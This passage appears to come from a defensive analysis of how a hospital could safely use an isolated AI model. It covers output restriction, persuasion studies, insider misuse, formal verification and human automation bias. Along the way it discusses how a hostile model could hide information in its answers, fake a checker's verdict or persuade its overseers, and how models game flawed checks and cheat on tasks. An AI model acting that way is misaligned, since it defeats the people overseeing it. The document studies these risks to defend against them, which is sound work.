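The protein figure is 300 positions times log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits each, because cells build proteins from 20 standard amino acids. The page figure is based on 95 printable characters. Readable English carries much less information, but the upper limit is safer for a model that might choose its words to hide something.

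Even if the chemist wrote all 20 names herself, the order in which the AI ranks them can carry 61 bits. Ten bits would be enough for an outsider who knew the code to identify one patient among 1,024. If the team needs only the best compound, it should ask for one name instead of a ranking. Bits also add up over time, so ten yes-or-no answers can carry as much information as one choice among 1,024 compounds.

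Counting bits measures how many different things a model could say, and it doesn't measure how much harm any of them could do. "Yes" is one bit, and if the question was whether a dose is safe, it can kill a patient. The advantage of a short list is that people can work out the harm in advance. Suppose the hospital decides beforehand what it will do after each possible answer, and somebody estimates the harm from each of those actions. Then

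harm ≤ the largest of H₁, H₂, …, H_N

where H₁ is the harm from acting on the first answer, and so on. This holds whether the model is honest, broken or hostile, since the most it can do is choose the worst item. It assumes that the estimates are right and that people do what they planned. A hospital that promised only to test the chosen compound in a dish, and then gave it to a patient, would lose the guarantee.

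The worst item on the list matters much more than the average one. If one of 1,024 compounds is dangerously toxic, a model that chose at random would pick it about 0.1% of the time, but a hostile model could pick it every time. So somebody has to check the whole list. At ten minutes per compound, this would take a chemist about 170 hours, or a month of work, which is feasible and could be done before the model answers anything.

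When the model designs a protein or a drug freely, its worst possible answer is the most harmful design that can be written in that format, including designs no person has thought of. The team cannot vet all 10³⁹⁰ possible proteins, so it can examine only the design it receives. Its safety then depends on whether tests can find what is wrong with that design.

Limiting the model to a list is a real loss, because the list can't include a molecule nobody has imagined, which may be the one the patients need. As a compromise, the hospital could let the model generate candidates and have people approve a list of them before the model makes a final choice. The guarantee would then depend on how well people examined each candidate, because the model wrote the list. In a long project, I expect many questions to fit a list, such as which of several known compounds to test next, so the team could let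 the model design molecules freely only for the few questions that require it.

### Persuading the reader

A written argument for a molecule may convince a chemist when the molecule alone would not. The best-known reason to worry about this is a set of five role-play games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the gatekeeper to release it three times. The games are weak evidence because the same man played the AI every time and the gatekeepers knew that nothing dangerous would get out. Even if the games had been a random sample, three successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

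Much better evidence appeared in June 2026 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI that tried to raise that rating, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

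| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained by the humans, compared with the control | AI's further lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the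 control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had made things up.

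A single printed page takes away some of these advantages. The model can't answer the chemist's doubts or change its approach when she hesitates, and she can put the page down and look up a claim. She also knows more about molecules than most participants knew about the policies, though knowledge helped only a little in the study. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones.

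However, the page still leaves room for a substantial volume of text. Its 3,000 characters hold about 500 words, much less than the roughly 1,900 the unrestricted AI wrote in a typical conversation, but more than the 350 or so it wrote when the researchers slowed it down. The slowed version still matched champion debaters. This comparison is rough because nobody in the study read a page, the participants were judging politics, and the models were instructed to persuade them. A model that is only reporting a molecule may not try to persuade anybody.

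The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This suggests that the hospital shouldn't make an irreversible decision soon after reading a persuasive page. The study doesn't show how long to wait, because it measured nothing between the end of the conversation and the fifth month.

The hospital can reduce persuasion with fairly little effort. The printing program could put the structure and the argument on separate pages, so that the chemist records her opinion of the molecule before she reads the argument for it. The team could cap the argument at about a hundred words. It should also limit follow-up questions, because each one gives the model another turn and makes the exchange more like the conversations in the study. None of this guarantees that she will notice a flaw.

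### Misuse by authorised staff

A model can be honest, accurate and well isolated and still help an employee who wants to hurt people. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other sources. If the employee could find the same information in a library, the model has added little to the danger.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a danger. The hospital can't download Mythos 5. But if open-weight models are about four months behind in biology, as Epoch AI estimates they are in general, something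 comparable may soon be available to download without a provider's safeguards.

The largest public experiment on uplift in a physical laboratory found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

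Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. People with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped modestly or not at all, but a very large effect on a typical task looks unlikely. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

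The trial was too small for such difficult work. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The models are now more than a year old, and the participants had laboratory equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

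For the hospital, the bigger problem is that its staff aren't novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that experts can use the same models more effectively. A trained chemist with her own laboratory is closer to Anthropic's well-resourced actor than to an undergraduate new to lab work. The trial is therefore somewhat reassuring about a curious visitor who gets into the room, but offers very little reassurance about a malicious employee.

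Restricting the output helps against the employee as well as the model, because a 10-bit answer is too short to contain a recipe. But if the employee writes the list, they can fill it with dangerous substances and ask which is the most potent. The answer would be harmful even though it is only a few bits long, so a colleague has to approve the list and the question together.

The Department of Energy warns that a model's outputs can be restricted as well as its inputs. Code, analyses and summaries produced from controlled data may need the same handling and review as the data, and so may any output that describes dual-use methods, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. A page that draws on patient records should therefore stay under the same rules as the records, even if it names nobody. A page that describes how to make a toxic compound may need restrictions even if every paper the model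 read was public, because the model may have assembled a set of steps that no single paper contained.

Under the same guidance, teams should name the person responsible for each consequential action and should not rely on an approval step that hides the exact action from the approver. The hospital's second checker should therefore see the question and the list as well as the answer, because a page showing only "compound 417" looks the same whether the list held possible medicines or poisons.

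## Which results can be verified without trusting the model?

A short list and a second reader limit the damage a bad answer can do, but they don't establish whether the answer is right. To verify it, the chemist needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model. Some kinds of answer can be verified much more fully than others.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. A person working by hand could try dividing by each prime number in turn, and would succeed only at the 23rd, 83. Once the model outputs 83 × 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer, without any need to trust the model or know how it found the factors. The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second,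 but no publicly known method can recover them from their product in a practical time on ordinary computers.

The words "greater than 1" are part of the check. Without them, 1 × 8,051 would also pass.

Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to check than claims that something does. For example, no two smaller whole numbers multiply to 8,053, but to confirm this by division a person has to try all 24 primes below its square root. Mathematicians know faster ways to check that a number is prime, but nobody has a shortcut for checking that a molecule has no harmful effect, which is also a claim that something doesn't exist.

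Some research results are as easy to check as a factorisation. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 three researchers announced one with 668 rows, which they had found with Claude's help. Until then, 668 was the smallest size for which nobody had found one. Anybody can check the matrix by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer moments. At 3,000 characters a page, the grid would fill about 149 pages, so it could leave an airgapped room on paper.

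### Four kinds of answer

The table ranks answers by how little judgement it takes to check them, not by their value. For example, a physician learns far more about a drug from an experiment than from a theorem.

| Answer | Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof assistant checks every step | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people meant |
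| Prediction | People compare it with data the model never saw | The model is about this accurate on similar cases | Whether the next case is similar, and whether the data were really new to the model |
| Claim about a physical thing | An experiment | This sample behaved this way under these conditions | Other conditions, longer times, and anything nobody measured |
| Claim resting on judgement | Specialists read it | Informed people found no fault | Any fault they missed |

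The hospital can check the model's predictions against its own unpublished results. Suppose it has tested 100 compounds against the enzyme, and the model correctly predicts whether they work for 90 of them. The model's success rate on similar compounds is then probably between about 83% and 94%, even if nobody understands its reasoning. The 90% doesn't carry over to molecules the model designs itself, because they don't come from the same group as the compounds the hospital chose. The results also have to be new to the model, so measurements made after the hospital downloaded it are the safest test.

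An experiment tests a thing directly, so its result doesn't depend on the model's account, as in the laboratory tests of Claude's vault genes. But a molecule that blocks an enzyme in a dish may act differently in a liver, so a drug has to pass many further tests.

Claims in the bottom row include a theory of why a disease gets worse, or a summary of forty papers. People can often check part of such a claim more firmly. For example, a program can look up whether a cited paper exists. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that does this, and mentions 100 invented references in papers from the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, each missed by three to five expert reviewers. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim is more work, and human authors often get it wrong. Samsonau cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%, most of them major. The tool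 looks up references in online databases, so the hospital would have to run it outside the room.

A mathematical proof written in ordinary English also belongs in the bottom row. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at First Proof, ten research problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, at least five attempts were probably right, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

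### What a proof assistant checks

Writing a proof in Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent claims, moves it from the bottom row to the top. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language. The proof can call on large helper programs that search for steps. Lean turns this into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects a faulty chain whether the fault came from a bug in a helper program or from a model trying to deceive people. People have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not the model.

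Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an unfinished proof through, and an author can add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) counts a proof as successful only if it uses neither. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so checking for both loopholes takes seconds.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the hospital has a mathematical model of how the body clears a drug, and wants a proof that some dose is both effective and safe for every patient. Someone could carelessly formalize this as the claim that for every patient, some dose is effective and safe. This claim is much weaker, because the dose may differ from patient to patient, but the two look almost the same in symbols. The kernel would accept a correct proof of the weaker claim. Lean's conventions can also mislead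 people. In its natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a proof that the amount of drug in the blood never falls below zero could be valid but show nothing about the drug.

Careful people make such mistakes fairly often. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians wrote and reviewed formal versions of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal, then had AI models search them for errors. The models found mistakes in the formal statements for 11 papers. For another seven, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed all of these before releasing the dataset. By October 2026, 511 corrections of this kind had been accepted into FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements. The models were useful for finding errors because a person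 could confirm each mistake they pointed to. They reported no errors for the other 32 papers, which is weaker evidence that those statements are correct, though nobody has found a further error since the release.

Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports an argument by Kallel and El Louadi that the statements people must audit are a small fraction of a kernel-checked proof.

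Formal proofs can be too long to print practically. Liu reports that OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, or about 4,600 pages at 50 lines a page. The hospital could instead run Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, on a second computer inside the room and print only the statement, the axioms and the verdict. The model must not be able to alter that computer, because otherwise it might be able to fake the verdict.

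### A correct theorem with a doubtful paper

When the kernel accepts a proof of the right statement, the theorem is established, but the English paper that comes with the proof may still be wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was sound.

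Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In the other, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They say the Lean certificate doesn't verify the paper, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

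Despite the mismatch, a reader who needs only the final theorem can rely on the certificate, provided the formal statement is right, but can't rely on it when borrowing a formula from the middle of the paper. The headline also needs checking, because OpenAI's theorem concerns a fluid subject to an outside force, and Liu notes that it leaves the unforced version of the problem open.

### The 722 manuscripts

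On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the unverified results could contain errors, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

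OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

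The error's spread is a warning for any laboratory that builds one AI answer on another. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised it affected several manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. This seems right, because readers would have had much less work separating the verified results from the rest, even though OpenAI would have got fewer headlines.

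Independent checking since then has covered only a small part of the release:

- Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field of number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae.
- Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 families chosen for their famous problems and labelled 19 as having a formal proof of the main result. Xie didn't run the kernel on any of them, and notes that OpenAI's own catalogue marks their review status "unchecked".
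- Liu reports that an AI system called OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu's own group built the system, and a mistake in a proof doesn't always overturn its conclusion.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that haven't been verified in Lean. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how much to trust the results it did publish. In four thousand attempts, a model has many chances to produce a wrong proof that looks right, and the people who choose what to publish will miss some of these errors.

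Poor writing slows checking. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the famous results, which it called "a serious hallucination", but that answer is no more verified than the manuscript.

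Even a valid proof doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. If somebody has already tested a molecule, the hospital may be able to use the existing safety data, but somebody else may also hold a patent on it.

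Two later claims differ in whether outsiders can check them. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Outsiders cannot check the 1,147-page proof because OpenAI is keeping it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, Hindustan Times reports. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. He released it as a Lean formalisation of reportedly 17 million lines, with a short note, according to Liu. Anyone with enough computing power can run Lean's kernel on the proof, though no person will read it all, and the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. If the kernel accepts the proof and the axioms are the usual ones, mathematicians can believe the theorem long before they understand why it is true.

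### When the check is wrong

Checks are often less reliable than they look. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source software and runs automated tests on its repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, so they may have passed some tests by remembering the answers.

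A program can check answers to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, but checking answers doesn't catch mistakes in the problems themselves. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Cheating also makes a model's results difficult to score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they score cheating. Counting cheated tasks as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. Neither is clearly right, since a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly. METR said the figures were not robust.

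These faults do more harm when a model is optimised to pass the check, because it may do so by exploiting whatever the check overlooks, without meeting the check's purpose. The July attack on Hugging Face was probably an extreme case, and the Lean mismatches are a milder one. As Bastounis and colleagues describe the process, an AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that loop rewards staying close to the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI has an incentive to prove the theorem some other way.

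Suppose the hospital lets its model propose a million molecules and keeps those that score best in a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits the enzyme. Such programs tend to overrate large molecules, so many of the top candidates may score well only because they are large.

When good answers are rare, many of the candidates that pass a test are wrong, even if the model isn't exploiting the test's flaws. If one candidate in 100 is sound and the test wrongly passes 5% of the others, about six candidates pass and only one is sound. A model that has learned what the test overlooks can make the share of sound candidates much smaller. The hospital's best defence is a second check that works on a different principle and that the model hasn't been optimised against, such as a laboratory measurement after the docking score. People should also write down what counts as success before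 the model starts.

### Why no procedure can check everything

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will finish, and then does the opposite.

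The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there were a harm detector that could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm anyone.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in a simulation where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. Give the new program to the detector. If the detector answers "harmful", T finishes. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
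4. The detector has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, and nobody can solve the halting problem for all of them, the detector can't exist.

The hospital doesn't need a perfect detector. The theorem shows that no procedure can be right about every program, but it leaves open whether people can check this particular one. The halting question is easy with a time limit, because someone can test whether a program finishes within an hour on a given input by running it for an hour on an isolated machine.

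The theorem also allows a cautious procedure that approves only programs that come with a proof that they meet a safety specification. This procedure would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if the specification covers the harm people fear.

Bastounis and colleagues argue for a similar theoretical limit, that translating mathematical English faithfully into a formal language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. They still found their two mismatches by carefully comparing the paper with the code.

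Chemists can make and test a molecule that the model prints, but nobody can write "harmless to patients" as a formal statement for a proof kernel to check, and the tests may be far too long or expensive to carry out. These are bigger obstacles than computability, since the molecule is one finite object. If the printed answer is complex software, testing alone can't certify it, because any practical set of tests covers only a tiny share of the situations in which the program might run.

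## How well do people check what a model tells them?

A proof assistant can't check most of what the hospital wants from its model, so a chemist and a physician have to read the pages and decide whether they are correct. Researchers can measure how well people do this by giving them wrong answers on purpose and counting how many they accept. Most of the good measurements come from medicine.

### Following a wrong suggestion

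Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the clearest estimate of this bias in doctors comes from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the product was a simulation. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

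| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so part of the drop is the loss of useful help and the rest is harm. A 2026 breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, has a similar weakness. It counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. Still, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right, even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave them plenty of chances to become suspicious. They would have far fewer chances with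 a model that is wrong one time in a hundred.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The study is small, and a false alarm usually harms a patient less than a missed tumour.

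A language model also gives reasons, which may make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

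The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice that was flawed half the time scored 73.3%. The first group named the right diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. The drop on the flawed cases was probably larger, since the second group's averages also include cases with sound advice. Using the model was optional, but about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. A copy of the trial's registration on MedPath describes the errors as subtle, but says trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

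Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which a model explained its diagnoses to laypeople and physicians. The laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the model was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the model gave a convincing rationale for bad advice.

The two results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to confirm independently. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline, so the wrong advice did more harm than the loss of good advice alone would have. If difficulty explains the difference, the hospital should expect its checkers to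 do worse than the Columbia physicians. A physician can compare a diagnosis with hundreds of patients she has seen, but the hospital's checkers have no such cases to draw on because no patient has taken the new molecule.

People checking a model's answer can't rely on feeling sure, either. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain. The students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

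People are better at catching errors that a model makes by accident. In a trial of AMIE, Google's medical model, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* says that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and that cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

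### Losing the skill to notice

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may still be able to see the tumour, but she didn't look hard enough because the machine had already given an answer. A doctor who has worked with AI for a year might no longer see the tumour even when she looks carefully. Researchers call this deskilling, and they can only detect it by testing doctors without the AI.

A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate was 28.4% before the doctors' hospitals began using AI and 22.4% afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted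 for the patients' age and sex.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
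|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp changed by somewhere between a 24% fall and a 12% rise. Budzyń and colleagues had estimated a 31% fall, which lies outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths. The result for the inexperienced doctors is less reassuring than it looks, because they were on average about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes a reassuring signal.

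The evidence for deskilling is mixed, while the evidence that people follow wrong suggestions is fairly strong. The hospital can guard against deskilling by having its chemist design and assess some molecules without the model. This practice matters most for a junior colleague who joins after the model arrives, because she may never learn to judge a molecule unaided. But practice alone won't stop a skilled chemist from accepting a bad page when she is in a hurry.

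### Experts reading a model's research

The doctors in these experiments had minutes for each case, while researchers who check a scientific result can take days, and some of them know the question better than anyone else.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers of this kind. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on it good enough for the same conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and full access to the web, but couldn't see the original paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the result as they would any other submission.

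The reviewers gave one paper 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, and were confident in their verdicts. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too quickly, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed there. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

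This shows that well-prepared experts can recognise bad research from a model even when the engineering is good. It doesn't show that they would find one subtle fault in a strong paper, because these papers were weak throughout and both exceeded the conference's page limit. The reviewers may also have been harsher than usual, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the question by their own method. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that several of them were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

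Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line, however. The hospital's chemist, who may have worked on the enzyme for years, is closer to the original authors than to a conference reviewer, but this advantage shrinks when the model proposes a kind of molecule she has never worked with.

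The agents' writing also made the reviewers' work harder. David Africa, one of the reviewers, called it "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that it obscured what the agent had done. This was partly because, when AI reviewers called an experiment unsound, the agents tended to narrow the claim and add a caveat, and seldom designed a better experiment. A checker at the hospital who sends a page back with objections could get a more careful-sounding page about the same bad molecule.

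### When there is more to check

People also check less thoroughly when a model produces more than they can read. The best figures come from programming, where developers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told the engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

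| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests tripled, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Some of the unmerged requests may still have been waiting for a decision.

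The merge rate can't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. It measures how often changes are accepted, and once the standard for acceptance has become more lenient, a bad change can be merged as easily as a good one. The rate of reversals is better evidence, since a large increase in broken code would have forced developers to undo more of it. He and colleagues reasonably take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse only the faults they notice, and they may repair a fault with a new change instead. Both rates count a change as a success if it contains a security hole that nobody has found, or if it works today but nobody will understand it in two years. The number of reversals per developer also rose about 1.4 times, and their share of all changes stayed low only because other changes grew faster.

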